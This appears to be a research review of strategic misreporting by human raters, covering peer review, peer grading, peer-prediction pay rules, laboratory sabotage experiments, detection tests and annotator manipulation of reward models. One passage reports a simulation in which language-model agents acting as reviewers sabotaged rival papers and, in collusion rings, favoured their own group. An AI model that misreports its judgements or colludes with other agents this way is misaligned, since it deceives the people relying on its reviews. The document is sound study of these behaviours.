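# Strategic misreporting by human raters: evidence from peer review, grading, online ratings and crowdwork

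## What strategic misreporting is and how it can be detected

Many decisions rest on people rating the work of others. Scientists review papers that compete for places at a conference, students grade each other's essays, colleagues fill in the forms that decide promotions, and workers on online platforms label data for pay. Whoever runs such a system wants to know what the raters believe, but a false report sometimes serves a rater better than a true one. Researchers call such false reporting strategic misreporting, strategic behaviour or manipulation. They have studied it most closely in peer review and peer grading, where raters often compete with the people they rate. Recently, they have also begun to study it among the people whose judgements developers use to train AI models.

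### Belief and report

A sincere report is a rating, ranking or choice that matches what the rater believes. A strategic misreport differs from that belief because the difference benefits the rater.

Suppose a reviewer who has submitted a paper to a conference must score a rival's paper from 1 to 10. If she thinks it deserves a 7 and writes 7, her report is sincere. If she thinks it deserves a 7 but writes 1, hoping that its rejection will open a place for her own paper, she has misreported strategically. If she skims the abstract and writes 5 to finish quickly, this is low-effort answering, because she has formed no judgement and is not trying to influence the result. If she reads carefully, finds the central proof unsound and writes 3 where two other reviewers write 8, this is honest disagreement, because all three are reporting sincerely.

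Under the definition above, a report distorted by unconscious bias is still sincere. A reviewer may read a rival's paper more severely than she would read a stranger's, without noticing, and come to believe that it is worth a 4. If she writes 4, her interest has lowered the score, but she has reported what she believes. Huang, Shum and colleagues (2019) write in *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment* that personal interest can distort ratings "wittingly or unwittingly". *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) has a stricter usage, in which "lone wolf" dishonesty means that reviewers deliberately manipulate their reviews to help their own papers. It treats this separately from inconsistency, bias, subjectivity and miscalibration (two people using the same scale differently).

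*Removing Bias and Incentivizing Precision in Peer-grading* (2018) models peer grading in two steps, which separates carelessness from dishonesty. The grader first chooses how closely to read the paper, which determines how noisy her impression of it is. She then chooses whether to add something to that impression when she reports it. Her report is r = q + e + b, where q is the paper's true score, e is the error in her impression and b is the amount she knowingly adds. Low effort makes e larger, and strategic misreporting is a nonzero b. Unconscious bias would have to be part of e, as an error that leans one way, and an outsider who sees only r cannot distinguish that bias from b.

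The pattern of a rater's reports is also not enough to show whether she is misreporting strategically. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) defines an uninformed strategy as one in which the rater's reports follow the same distribution regardless of what she saw. Both a bored reviewer who gives every paper a 5 and a calculating one who gives every rival a 1 fit this definition.

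### Four ways a false report can pay

The most familiar motive for misreporting is to lower a competitor's chances. A conference has a limited number of places, so a bad score for one paper slightly improves the prospects of the others. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review*, call a review process strategyproof if it removes this motive: with everybody else's rankings held fixed, a reviewer cannot affect the position of any paper in which she has a conflict of interest by changing her own ranking. A conference could meet that condition by ignoring its reviewers and publishing an arbitrary list, so Xu and colleagues also require the final ranking to respect any agreement among the reviewers.

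A reviewer can also inflate a score to gain or return a favour. For example, she may think an ally's paper deserves a 5 but give it a 10, expecting the same treatment for her own paper at this conference or another. A group of authors and reviewers who agree to favour one another's submissions is called a collusion ring.

Some payment rules also reward raters less for telling the truth. These rules matter most where nobody knows the right answer, as in peer grading or data labelling, the settings that motivate *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025). Without an answer key, a platform can pay people based on how their reports relate to those of others. This approach is called peer prediction, and careless versions can reward misreporting. In an example from Shnayder and colleagues, two raters each see one of two signals. Both see the first signal 40 percent of the time and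 the second 30 percent of the time, and otherwise they see different signals. If a platform pays each rater one unit for agreeing, two honest raters earn 0.7 each on average, while two raters who always give the same answer, whatever they see, earn 1 each.

A rule by Dasgupta and Ghosh, which Shnayder and colleagues build on, fixes this by subtracting a unit whenever the two raters' answers to *different* tasks agree. Honest raters agree across unrelated tasks about half the time (0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505), so they now earn 0.7 − 0.505 = 0.195. Raters who always give the same answer earn 1 − 1 = 0. The analysis assumes that raters care only about their pay. Shnayder and colleagues explicitly exclude cases like someone misdescribing a restaurant to send it customers.

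A rater may also misreport to move a collective result towards what she wants, even if she has no entry in the contest, no ally to help and no bonus to gain. Suppose three people rate a film. Two give it a 4, and the third thinks it deserves a 7 and wants the published average to be as close to 7 as possible. If she writes 7, the average is 5, but if she writes 10, it is 6. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how people who judge the answers of AI models might similarly misreport to pull the finished model towards their own beliefs and goals. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), such raters become strategic once they understand how the developer combines their answers. Both papers rely on the theoretical result that the standard training method pools judgements much as a Borda count does. A Borda count is a voting rule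 that awards points by rank, and voters can gain from misreporting under it. The result shows that raters have an incentive to misreport, but finding out whether they do so requires empirical evidence.

### What one low score is worth

Suppose a conference averages the scores of three reviewers, who all think a certain paper deserves a 7. One of them has a competing paper and gives it a 1, so the mean falls from 7 to (7 + 7 + 1)/3 = 5. Her own paper benefits only if the lower mean turns the other paper's acceptance into a rejection and the open place then goes to hers, so her expected gain is the product of those two chances.

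Li, Li and colleagues (2026) simulate large machine-learning conferences in *When Reviews Gate Access* and give a formula for a reviewer's chance of getting the freed place. If every rejected paper is equally likely to move up, a reviewer with q of the |Q| rejected papers gets the place with probability q/|Q|. The example here assumes that the conference accepts 30 percent of entries (the simulated conferences accept 27 percent) and that the 2-point drop gets the rival paper rejected half the time.

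- With 10 entries, 7 fail. If the reviewer's own paper is one of them, her gain is 1/2 × 1/7, or about 0.07 of an acceptance.
- With 10,000 entries, 7,000 fail, and her gain is 1/2 × 1/7,000, or about 0.00007. She would have to do this some 14,000 times to get one paper in.

If her own paper was going to be accepted anyway, she gains nothing in either contest. The figure of one half is probably too high. In the simulations, an inflated score changed the decision for only about 31 percent of the papers that received one, because most papers are too far from the cutoff for one score to matter. But the same factor applies to both contests, so it does not affect the comparison.

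The assumption of equal chances is more questionable. A freed place normally goes to the best of the rejected papers, so a reviewer who knows that her own paper is just below the cutoff has much more to gain than the formula implies. She may well know this in a class of ten, but she can hardly guess it at a conference with 10,000 papers. If the organisers fill a separate quota in each field, however, papers compete only within their field, and a conference with 10,000 papers split equally among 100 fields amounts to 100 separate contests of 100 papers each.

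In a large pool, even a weak penalty outweighs the gain from dishonest reviewing. Li and colleagues audit 1 percent of dishonest reviews and bar the offender from submitting for two rounds. An author who submits one paper a round, with a 30 percent chance of acceptance each time, therefore faces an expected loss of 0.01 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.006 acceptances. The gain is about twelve times that loss in the contest of 10, but less than an eightieth of it in the contest of 10,000. Self-interest gives people a reason to downgrade rivals in classrooms and on small panels, and almost none at a very large venue. However, people don't necessarily do this calculation, and some may mark a rival down out of spite.

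The other motives don't shrink in the same way. A favour benefits one particular paper, so its value isn't spread over thousands of strangers. The main obstacle is being assigned the ally's paper. In a simulated pool of 10,000 reviewers, a ring of 20 members won 0.243 percent of its papers through collusion when the conference assigned reviewers at random, and 71.0 percent when it granted 30 percent of the members' requests to review one another. A payment per task need not depend on how many other people are working. A rater who wants to shift an average does lose influence as the crowd grows, because one person among n can move it by only 1/n of whatever she adds to her own score.

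### Detecting misreports without seeing beliefs

If a reviewer thinks a paper deserves a 7 but gives it a 1, the conference has a record of only the 1. Asking her won't help much, because anyone with a reason to misreport also has a reason to deny it. She may also disguise the misreporting. *Catch Me if I Can* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2020) cites earlier work suggesting that reviewers lower some scores and raise others, which leaves the overall distribution looking normal. Researchers therefore look at many raters together and substitute something observable for belief, which they can do in three ways.

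The first method is to assign incentives at random. If chance decides which raters stand to gain from giving a low score, the two groups should hold similar beliefs about similar work, so a gap between their scores comes from the incentive. *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, published in The Conversation, describes a laboratory game that used this method. Its 144 participants drew images and scored one another's from 0 to 10. In one condition, each image chosen for an exhibition earned a fixed reward, while in the other, the artists whose images were chosen shared the reward.

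A design like this shows that the incentive changed the scores, but not that raters knowingly misreported, since competition might also alter what they believe. Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, tried to separate the two effects. Students stuffed envelopes for half an hour, then counted and graded each other's output. In one tournament, a supervisor's assessment alone decided who won a $25 bonus, so raters could gain nothing by underrating a peer. In another, the peers' ratings counted. Compared with an outside assessor, peers undervalued each other's output by almost one envelope when their ratings had no effect and by about two when they did. Carpenter and colleagues therefore attributed 47 percent of the under-rating to an emotional, perhaps unconscious, response to competition and 53 percent to strategy. The split is rough because it assumes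 that the two effects simply add up, and because the smaller gap was only marginally significant (p = 0.09).

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely hand out incentives by lot, and they turn to a comparison group of raters with no stake. Huang and colleagues used five years of ratings from a Chinese professional service firm in which employees rated everyone in their department. Colleagues of the same rank competed for promotion; colleagues of different ranks did not. The firm also had fixed requirements for promotion, such as tenure and project experience, and one would expect a person who had met them to receive somewhat better ratings. Without manipulation that premium should be the same from both groups:

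(competitors' rating if passed − competitors' rating if not) − (others' rating if passed − others' rating if not) = 0

A negative result means that competitors withhold credit that everyone else gives. If people are uniformly harsher or kinder to their own rank, the difference cancels out. But differences in knowledge can still affect the result, because people who work side by side may know that a colleague with the right certificates does poor work. Stelmakh and colleagues add that raters with and without a stake may produce different rankings even when nobody manipulates, because their incentives also differ in other ways.

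Their own test needs no outside group. It checks whether reviewers' rankings improve the standing of the reviewers' own submissions by more than chance would. (The best way to cheat with a ranking depends on where the reviewer's own work stands, whereas with averaged scores it is always to give the lowest mark.) The test requires that papers be assigned to reviewers at random and that reviewers' honest preferences be unrelated to their own work. The second condition can fail because, for example, someone who writes theoretical papers may sincerely prefer theory.

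The remaining substitute is an objective measure of quality. Carpenter and colleagues hired a US Postal Service letter carrier, who had no stake in the outcome, to count the envelopes and judge whether the post office could deliver them. The count is the stronger evidence because it leaves no room for differences of opinion. A student who reports nine envelopes from a box of twelve has either miscounted or misreported deliberately, and honest miscounts should go in both directions. A grade for handwriting leaves more room for sincere disagreement, so the experimenters expected saboteurs to feel more comfortable using it. In the drawing game, 620 outside evaluators rated the images. Their ratings are the opinions of disinterested strangers, so they are closer to a comparison group than to a measure of the truth.

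A benchmark of this kind can show that a report is wrong. Showing that it is strategic also requires evidence that the errors follow the raters' interests, which careless errors would not. All of these methods estimate how much ratings shifted in a group, and they seldom justify a conclusion about a particular reviewer.

### Preference data and reward models

An annotator is a person who produces labels or judgements for training or testing an AI model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare two answers from a language model to the same question and choose the better one (*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Developers use these choices, called preference data, to fit a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer by giving each answer a score r. They then train the language model to produce answers that score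 highly. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If 75 of 100 annotators choose A, the fitted gap between the scores is ln(75/25), or about 1.10. If 10 of those 75 instead choose B against their own belief, the gap shrinks to ln(65/35), or about 0.62, and the data don't show which ten choices were false. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the method as one component of today's post-training, the stage that makes a raw language model useful, alongside training on example answers and on tasks whose results a computer can check. It is used mainly for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify, where quality is hardest to measure objectively.

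## Laboratory experiments with reviewers who compete

In a laboratory, experimenters can let reviewers earn real money by misreporting but leave them free to be honest. Some other experimenters instead instruct participants to cheat. Experimenters who leave the choice to reviewers can also work out in advance what scores a person who cared only about the money would give. In most of these games, that is the lowest possible score for every rival. The difference between that score and the scores people actually gave roughly measures how honest people remain when dishonesty carries no penalty.

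### Counting and grading envelopes

Carpenter and colleagues divided 160 students into 20 sessions of eight for their envelope experiment, the final version of which appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2010. Each letter took 60 to 90 seconds to print, stuff and address by hand. When the students assessed each other's work, they counted every envelope but judged the quality of only one from each person, chosen at random, on a scale from 0 to 1. A student's adjusted output was the count multiplied by the quality score, and the student earned a dollar for each adjusted envelope.

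Half of the sessions were tournaments for the $25 bonus, and half had no bonus. Where peers' ratings counted, pay depended on the average of eight assessments, one from the supervisor and seven from the other students. Without a bonus, it made no significant difference who did the assessing, so Carpenter and colleagues pooled those sessions.

The bonus was large compared with the earnings of about $11 in sessions without one. A student whose ratings counted could improve her chance of winning it, without losing anything herself, by reporting zero envelopes for everyone else. Each assessor had an eighth of the weight, so a single zero would take a rival with 12 adjusted envelopes down to 10.5, which could easily change the winner in a close session.

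| Average per student | No bonus | Bonus, supervisor decides | Bonus, peers' ratings count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes produced | 13.65 | 14.78 | 12.30 |
| Adjusted output according to the letter carrier | 11.12 | 12.29 | 9.63 |
| Adjusted output according to peers | 11.74 | 11.34 | 7.60 |

When their ratings could decide the bonus, students credited their rivals with 7.60 adjusted envelopes on average. The letter carrier who served as the outside judge credited them with 9.63, and a purely selfish rater would have credited them with 0. The students' average was therefore about a fifth of the way from honesty to pure self-interest, and part of that difference probably came from the emotional response to competition that also appeared when ratings had no effect. Forty students each rated seven others in these sessions, and only nine of the 280 possible counts were zero.

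The errors closely matched the raters' interests. Carpenter and colleagues found systematic undercounting only when the ratings affected pay and the rated student had produced more than the rater. In that case, raters typically reported a lead of four envelopes as three. They distorted the quality grades more. Even for a rival who had produced as much as the rater, the estimates imply a markdown of about 0.19 on the 0-to-1 scale when ratings affected pay, and 0.10 when they didn't. As the rival's lead grew, the markdown kept growing when ratings affected pay but levelled off when they didn't. Resentment of better workers alone would not explain that difference, because students could resent better workers in both tournaments.

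The possibility of sabotage also reduced effort. Students produced about two and a half fewer envelopes when peers could influence the bonus than when only the supervisor could. They even produced fewer than students who had no bonus to compete for. Carpenter and colleagues attribute the drop to students expecting inaccurate reports from their peers. In the tournament with peer ratings, only 60 percent thought that the others would report their output correctly, against 88 percent of the whole sample, and the drop disappears once the regression controls for this answer. However, students answered the question in an exit survey, after they had rated each other, so some who had just undercounted a rival's output may have assumed that others did the same. The same doubt applies to the finding that students who expected accurate reports undercounted their rivals by almost one envelope less.

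### The Art Exhibition Game

Judging a scientific paper is partly a matter of taste, unlike counting envelopes, so the drawing game with 144 participants is closer to peer review. Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016) report the full results in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*. One of them explains in The Conversation that each participant chose an exhibition to submit an image to, much as a scientist chooses a journal, and in each round scored three other people's images without knowing who had made them. Each displayed image earned a fixed reward in the non-competitive condition, while in the competitive condition the artists whose images were displayed split the reward.

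The selfish score follows from that rule. Let R be the reward at one exhibition and n the number of images on display there. Each successful artist receives R/n. If one of them can get a rival's image rejected, she receives R/(n − 1) instead, so her gain is

R/(n − 1) − R/n = R/(n(n − 1)).

If a reviewer's image is one of four on display, keeping a rival's image out would raise her share of the reward from a quarter to a third. Suppose an image needs an average score of 5, and two other reviewers have given a rival's image a 6 and a 7. If she honestly gives it a 7, the average is 6.7 and the image goes on display. If she gives it a 0, the average is 4.3 and it doesn't. She can't know beforehand which of her scores will be decisive, but a low score never reduces her earnings, so a purely selfish reviewer gives a 0 to every image that competes with her own at the same exhibition. Images at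 other exhibitions don't affect her earnings, and neither does anyone else's image in the non-competitive condition, so she has no financial reason to prefer one score to another for those images.

Some reviewers in the competitive condition marked down their direct rivals, and reviewers agreed with one another less than in the non-competitive condition. The rejection rate rose by 20 percent, according to RealKM's *Brain power* (2016), a knowledge management magazine's summary of the study.

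More rejections could also mean that competition made reviewers honestly stricter, but stricter reviewers should reject mostly weak images and leave better ones on display. Balietti and colleagues checked this with 23,627 ratings by outside evaluators recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The images on display were no better on average, because the reviewers had rejected more of the good work too. Competition did lead the artists to produce more varied and innovative images.

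The reviewers were still far from purely selfish. If all of them had given their direct rivals a 0, an image's success would have depended largely on how many of its three reviewers happened to be rivals, and little on its merit. But RealKM reports that competition neither improved nor worsened the validity of the outcome. This suggests that most of the information in the scores survived, but unlike the envelope counts, it doesn't quantify the reviewers' honesty.

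### How far people go when they could cheat completely

A more recent experiment, *Peer Evaluation Tournaments* (Dufwenberg, Görlitz and Gravert, 2024), gives such a number for a creative task. The researchers invited 140 people to a laboratory at the University of Gothenburg, put them in groups of five, and gave them three minutes to list unusual uses for a piece of paper. Each person then scored all five lists in the group, including their own, from 0 to 10 for originality. The person with the highest total won 500 Swedish kronor (about $50), and the others received 50. Participants learned how the scoring worked only after finishing their lists, so fear of sabotage could not have discouraged them from trying, as it may have done in the envelope experiment.

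Here the selfish report is a 10 for oneself and a 0 for each of the other four. Only eight people, or 5.7 percent, submitted it. On average, participants gave themselves 7.14 and the others 4.32. Both averages cover the same set of lists, so they would have been equal if everyone had scored accurately and honestly. The actual gap was 2.82 points, or 28 percent of the 10-point gap that purely selfish scoring would have produced. Some of it is probably not deliberate, since people may sincerely overrate their own ideas.

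Dufwenberg and colleagues think people hold back because they dislike being seen as cheats. In their model, a loser's utility is 0 and a winner's is

1 − θc̃,

where 1 is the value of the prize, c̃ is the amount of cheating that the other players believe she did, and θ is how much she minds their believing it. They measure cheating as the number of points she adds to her own true quality plus the average number she takes off each of the others. If nobody minds at all (θ = 0), everyone cheats as much as the rules allow, all five tie, and chance picks the winner.

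If people do mind, there is an equilibrium in which each player is sometimes honest and sometimes exaggerates. Expected cheating is then 1/θ, where the shame of winning equals the value of the prize. A weak player has to exaggerate more than a strong one to win, so she exaggerates less often. Better players therefore win more often, even though nobody is fully honest.

The experiment partly supports this. The researchers ranked the lists by the number, variety and rarity of their ideas. The player with the best list in a group won 38 percent of the time, and the player with the second best won 30 percent. If everyone had scored purely selfishly, each player would have had a 20 percent chance of winning, whereas the best player would always have won if scoring had been honest and accurate. The worst player never won, although under the model every player has some chance.

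The model also implies that people should cheat less when others can check the result. Dufwenberg and colleagues therefore told half the participants that everybody would see the researchers' ranking at the end. Only two of the eight purely selfish reports came from this half, but eight reports are too few to settle anything, and the announcement had no significant effect on how often the best player won. Reputation may also not have been what held people back, because the experimenters announced the winner only by an ID number and kept all the scores confidential, so a cheat had little reputation to lose. Ordinary reluctance to lie would produce the same partial cheating. Carpenter and colleagues had taken a similar view in their published article, remarking that sabotage has no material cost but does seem to have a psychological one.

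Dufwenberg and colleagues knew of only one earlier experiment on peer evaluation in tournaments, the one with envelopes. They changed the task, the group size and the prize, and let people score themselves, which makes the agreement between the two experiments more informative. In both, many people distorted their reports somewhat, but only a few did so as much as the rules allowed.

### Larger prizes and visible reviewers

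Balietti and Riedl (2021), in *Incentives, competition, and inequality in markets for creative production*, used a variation of the Art Exhibition Game to study how the distribution of prizes affects behaviour. They recruited players on Mechanical Turk and analysed 19 groups of nine, or 171 people, who played 12 rounds each. Each of three exhibitions accepted the submissions with the highest average scores until its places were filled. In the flat version, each exhibition had two places worth 250 tokens each. In the tiered version, the top exhibition had one place worth 500 tokens, the middle one had two worth 250 each, and the bottom one had four worth 125 each. Both versions paid out 1,500 tokens a round if every place was filled.

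Balietti and Riedl called a review strategic if it gave a direct competitor less than 0.5 out of 10. This rule identifies purely selfish scores, but it misses a reviewer who lowers a 7 to a 3 and wrongly includes one who honestly thinks an image is worthless. Such reviews were about as common in the tiered version as in the flat one, but in the tiered version they were concentrated at the top exhibition. The regression estimates imply that the odds of such a review at each of the two lower exhibitions were a little over half the odds at the top one.

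The result supports the claim that reviewers save their harshest scores for the contest in which removing one rival is worth most. This is narrower than the original hypothesis, which was that tiered prizes would make reviewers more strategic. Players also judged the top exhibition to be by far the least fair, partly because it rejected so many images.

Dropout weakens this comparison. Half of the tiered sessions lost at least one player, compared with 15 percent of the flat ones, and Balietti and Riedl analysed only the groups that stayed complete. The players who left tended to have fallen behind in earnings. If falling behind also makes people more inclined to retaliate, the remaining tiered groups would look more honest than tiered groups in general.

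An organiser can also change who sees the reviews. Leek, Taub and Pineda (2011), in *Cooperation between Referees and Authors Increases Peer Review Accuracy*, recruited six research laboratories at Johns Hopkins University, with 50 members ranging from graduate students to principal investigators. For 40 minutes, the members of each laboratory could either solve multiple-choice problems like those in a graduate admissions test or accept and reject each other's solutions. The two people with the most accepted solutions won $5 each. Three laboratories used closed review, in which solvers never learned who had reviewed them. The other three used open review, in which solvers learned who had reviewed them and a screen at the front of the room showed how many solutions each person had accepted.

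Under closed review, the selfish strategy in this game is not to review at all, because reviewing takes time away from solving problems and accepting a solution helps a competitor who will never know who accepted it. Players still completed 666 reviews across the six sessions. The reviews were informative, since 78 percent of the accepted solutions were correct, compared with 39 percent of the rejected ones. Reviewers may have rejected some correct solutions to sabotage competitors, but they can also get a test question wrong, and the game provides no way to distinguish sabotage from error.

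Open review made people more inclined to favour each other. Leek and colleagues called a pair of players cooperative if each accepted the other's solutions more often than solutions in general. Under open review, 22 percent of pairs were cooperative, compared with 9 percent under closed review (p = 0.018). Players who accepted more solutions under open review were more likely to have their own next solution accepted.

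This looks like an exchange of favours, which would be strategic misreporting in the other direction, but reviews between cooperative partners were 11 percent more accurate than other reviews. Good problem solvers may both submit correct solutions and recognise them, so two good players would often accept each other's work without doing any favours. The gap remained after Leek and colleagues adjusted for differences in the solvers' accuracy. However, each condition had only three laboratories, and the test that compared the pairs treated them as independent even when they came from the same laboratory. Overall, reviewers were about equally accurate under the two systems (p = 0.76), so there is no sign that openness eliminated sabotage or replaced it with damaging favouritism.

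### Do the results carry over to professional review?

Xu and colleagues quote the conclusion of the Art Exhibition Game to argue for protecting conferences against strategic reviewers. One objection is that students and online workers who anonymously score drawings for a few dollars are a poor guide to how a professor reviews a rival's paper. Balietti and Riedl partly agree. They write that controlled experiments can isolate causes but "are not a map of the real world", and they recommend adding trials in real institutions.

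The sums were small. Players in the tiered and flat markets earned $3.80 on average for 30 to 40 minutes. But the envelope bonus was worth more than twice a student's ordinary earnings, and the winner in Gothenburg took home ten times as much as anyone else in the group. People shaded their scores in all of these experiments, so evidently they will do so even when their careers are not at stake.

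It is less clear whether career rewards would tempt reviewers more. The pattern at the top exhibition suggests that sabotage is more common where the rewards are greater, and a publication that leads to a permanent job is worth far more than $50. But a player in a group of five or nine can see that her score may well decide the winner, whereas a reviewer at a conference with thousands of papers has almost nothing to gain from lowering one paper's score. The experiments don't show which of these differences matters more. Their results apply most directly to small contests with valuable prizes.

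Leek and colleagues studied working scientists who knew each other, but their game gives no separate estimate of sabotage. The main reason to generalise to professional reviewers is therefore that results were similar among American students, laboratory participants in Sweden and online workers. Professionals could still behave better than any of these groups. They have an interest in the quality of their field, whereas rejecting a drawing from an imaginary exhibition does little harm. A participant in a tournament might also regard an unfairly low score as a legitimate move in a game, but be ashamed to give one to a colleague's paper.

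Carpenter and colleagues tried to make their setting less artificial. The letters concerned real departmental business, and students could misrepresent particular rivals, whereas most earlier experiments had let players destroy output indiscriminately. They also cite evidence of sabotage outside the laboratory. Football teams put more effort into both scoring and dirty play when they had more to gain from winning, and workers in Australian manufacturing reported helping each other less where the incentives for promotion were strong. These cases show that competition leads people to harm or neglect rivals in ordinary life, but they don't involve false ratings, so they are weaker evidence that competitors misreport.

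Most professional reviewers are anonymous to authors, as players are in the laboratory. A more important difference is that an editor knows who the reviewer is and can read her reasons, while a player only submits a number. To get a good paper rejected, a reviewer has to give reasons that an informed reader will believe. That should discourage crude sabotage of the kind that Balietti and Riedl counted. It would do less to prevent slightly harsh judgements on matters of taste. The envelope experiment suggests that most people prefer this subtler form, because the students shaded quality grades more readily than counts.

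Balietti and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they suggest that their results could explain why many ground-breaking studies end up in lesser journals. An article in The Conversation gives the example of three leading medical journals that rejected all 14 of the most-cited articles in their discipline. But the same article notes that reviewers often disagree about innovative work and that editors then tend to reject it, so sincere reviewers could have produced the same 14 rejections.

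Each player in these experiments also competed alone, while academics often belong to groups whose members benefit from one another's success. Li and colleagues studied such groups using language models in place of people. In each of their games, 50 AI agents submitted papers to a simulated conference and reviewed each other's work, and ten of them formed two rings of five. They ran the game with two families of models, DeepSeek and Qwen. Agents outside the rings sabotaged rivals in 11 to 20 percent of their opportunities. Ring members, whose goal was to maximise the ring's total acceptances, sabotaged outsiders in 75 to 80 percent of their opportunities with DeepSeek and 30 to 32 percent with Qwen.

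A member of a five-agent ring has more reason to sabotage, because any of the five may get the freed place. Li and colleagues removed that reason by telling members to count only their own papers. DeepSeek members still sabotaged 39 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for agents outside the rings. For Qwen, the rates were 26 percent and 15 percent. A program that maximised its own acceptances showed no such effect (14 percent for members and 17 percent for others). The extra sabotage therefore came from membership itself, which fits earlier findings that language models favour their own group. This is not evidence about human reviewers, but experimenters could run the same comparison with people by adding teams to the Art Exhibition Game and paying each player only for her own images.

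## Experiments in which people are asked to manipulate a review

Some studies instruct people to manipulate a review, whereas participants in the drawing and envelope experiments decided for themselves whether to cheat. Such studies can't show how common manipulation is, but they provide reviews that are known to be manipulated, which ordinary data lacks. Researchers need these examples to develop methods for catching manipulators. They can also use them to measure how well people manipulate reviews and whether a detection method picks it up.

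Stelmakh and colleagues designed a game partly because students who grade real homework face an ethical barrier against cheating. Many would grade honestly, leaving few manipulations to study. The researchers told the players to manipulate their rankings to improve their own final position. Of the 55 players, 53 tried to do so in all five rounds, and the other two tried in four. Because the players were following instructions, these figures don't measure how often people would manipulate rankings unprompted.

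### Scores and rankings

The players ranked each other's work instead of scoring it, which makes manipulation harder. When a contest averages scores, giving every rival the lowest mark can never harm a reviewer's own work. In a ranking, a reviewer can't put every rival last, because moving one down moves another up.

Stelmakh and colleagues illustrate this with five reviewers who have each written one work. Each reviewer ranks three of the other four works, and a Borda count combines the rankings. In this case a first place is worth 3 points, a second place 2 and a third place 1, and the work with the most points wins. Call the works A to E, from best to worst, and suppose that chance produces this assignment:

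| Reviewer | Honest ranking of the three works she receives |
|---|---|
| Author of A | B, C, E |
| Author of B | A, D, E |
| Author of C | A, B, D |
| Author of D | B, C, E |
| Author of E | A, C, D |

If all five are honest, A gets 9 points, B 8, C 6, D 4 and E 3, which is the correct order. If only B's author cheats, by reversing her ranking to E, D, A, then A drops from 9 points to 7 and B wins with 8. But reversing a ranking can also hurt the cheater. If only D's author does it, E rises from 3 points to 5 and overtakes D, which falls from fourth place to last.

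Stelmakh and colleagues averaged over all possible assignments and found that no fixed reordering does better than honest ranking for every position a reviewer's own work might hold. To gain from reordering, a reviewer has to know how her work compares with the works she is judging, which a real reviewer can only guess.

Manipulation is also harder to detect in rankings than in scores. A reviewer who gives every rival the lowest score stands out because her average is so low. But every ranking of three works contains one first, one second and one third place, so a dishonest ranking has the same average as an honest one.

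### How players learned to manipulate

The players were students in a graduate course on artificial intelligence at Carnegie Mellon University. Each competed in a contest of 20 works, with values from 1 (worst) to 20 (best). The values changed every round. A player learned the value of her own work and of four others, then ranked those four. For the first four rounds, her opponents were programs that always ranked honestly. In the fifth, the students played against each other, knowing that the others were manipulating too.

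Suppose a player's own work is worth 10 and the four others are worth 16, 12, 7 and 2, so the honest ranking is 16, 12, 7, 2. In the first round, half of the players whose approach the researchers could classify reversed the honest order, which here gives 2, 7, 12, 16. Reversing gains nothing on average against honest opponents, because it tends to help players whose own work is strong and harm those whose own work is weak.

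A better approach is for the player to rank the works closest to her own last. She would report 2, 16, 7, 12, which differ from her own work by 8, 6, 3 and 2. This gives the top places to a work that can't overtake hers and one she has little hope of beating. If her opponents are honest, this approach improves her expected position wherever her own work ranks.

| Approach (share of classified players) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
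|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed the honest order | 50% | 33% | 5% | 3% | 6% |
| Put the closest rivals last | 37% | 53% | 93% | 96% | 78% |
| *Players not classified (of 55)* | 5 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 18 |

Nearly all the classified players had found the better approach by the fourth round, but they had a lot of help. After each of the first four rounds, the researchers told them whether their ranking did better on average than a random one. After the second round, the researchers also gave them a hint that explained more about how the game worked, and the biggest improvement came immediately afterwards. The players knew the exact value of every work they ranked, too. A reviewer at an annual conference has none of this information and would probably learn much more slowly, if at all.

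The players were worse at adapting to each other. In the fifth round, 78 percent of those classified still used the approach that works against honest opponents. Another 16 percent anticipated this and chose a ranking designed to counter it. The researchers couldn't classify 18 players, many of whom seemed to have no idea what to do.

### A statistical test for manipulated rankings

Stelmakh and colleagues used these rankings to try out their test for whether reviewers' rankings help their own work more than chance would. The test takes the final position of a reviewer's own work and subtracts the average position it would have had if she had ranked the same rivals in random order. A negative result means her ranking helped her.

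In the example with five works, B's author can rank her three rivals in six ways. B finishes second in two of them and first or joint first in the other four, so its average position is 1.33. Her result is B's actual position minus this average. Reversing the honest order puts B first and gives her 1 − 1.33 = −0.33, while ranking honestly puts B second and gives her 2 − 1.33 = 0.67.

However, an honest ranking can also help its author. When D's author is honest, D finishes fourth, while random rankings would put it at 4.33 on average. So her result is −0.33, the same as that of B's author, who cheated. One reviewer's result therefore can't prove that she cheated.

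The test adds up the results for all reviewers and compares the total with what it would be if they had written different works. A computer shuffles the authorship many times, never assigning a reviewer a work that she has ranked, and recalculates the total each time. Honest reviewers would have submitted the same rankings whichever works were theirs, so the real total should be similar to the shuffled totals. If the real total is lower than about 95 percent of the shuffled ones, the organiser concludes that some reviewers took their own work into account. When everyone is honest, the organiser reaches this conclusion at most 5 percent of the time.

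That guarantee depends on the assumptions that reviewers are assigned at random and that their honest judgements are unrelated to their own work. Random assignment is realistic for peer grading, but conferences usually match papers to reviewers' expertise. Violating the second assumption doesn't always make the test unreliable. Research on peer grading suggests that people who produce stronger work also grade more accurately, and when Stelmakh and colleagues simulated this pattern, the test still gave no more false alarms than it should.

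To measure how often the test detects manipulation, the researchers drew 20 of the 55 students to fill the 20 places, and repeated this 1,000 times for each round.

| How often the test detected manipulation | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With honest reference rankings | 61% | 57% | 87% | 100% | 9% |
| Without them | 17% | 2% | 16% | 1% | 8% |

The reference rankings show how an impartial judge would have ranked the same works. In a course, they could come from the instructor's grades, and simulations suggest that these needn't be very precise. The test uses the reference rankings to measure how much each ranking would have helped the player who submitted it if everybody else had been honest. If they aren't available, it has to use the other players' actual rankings.

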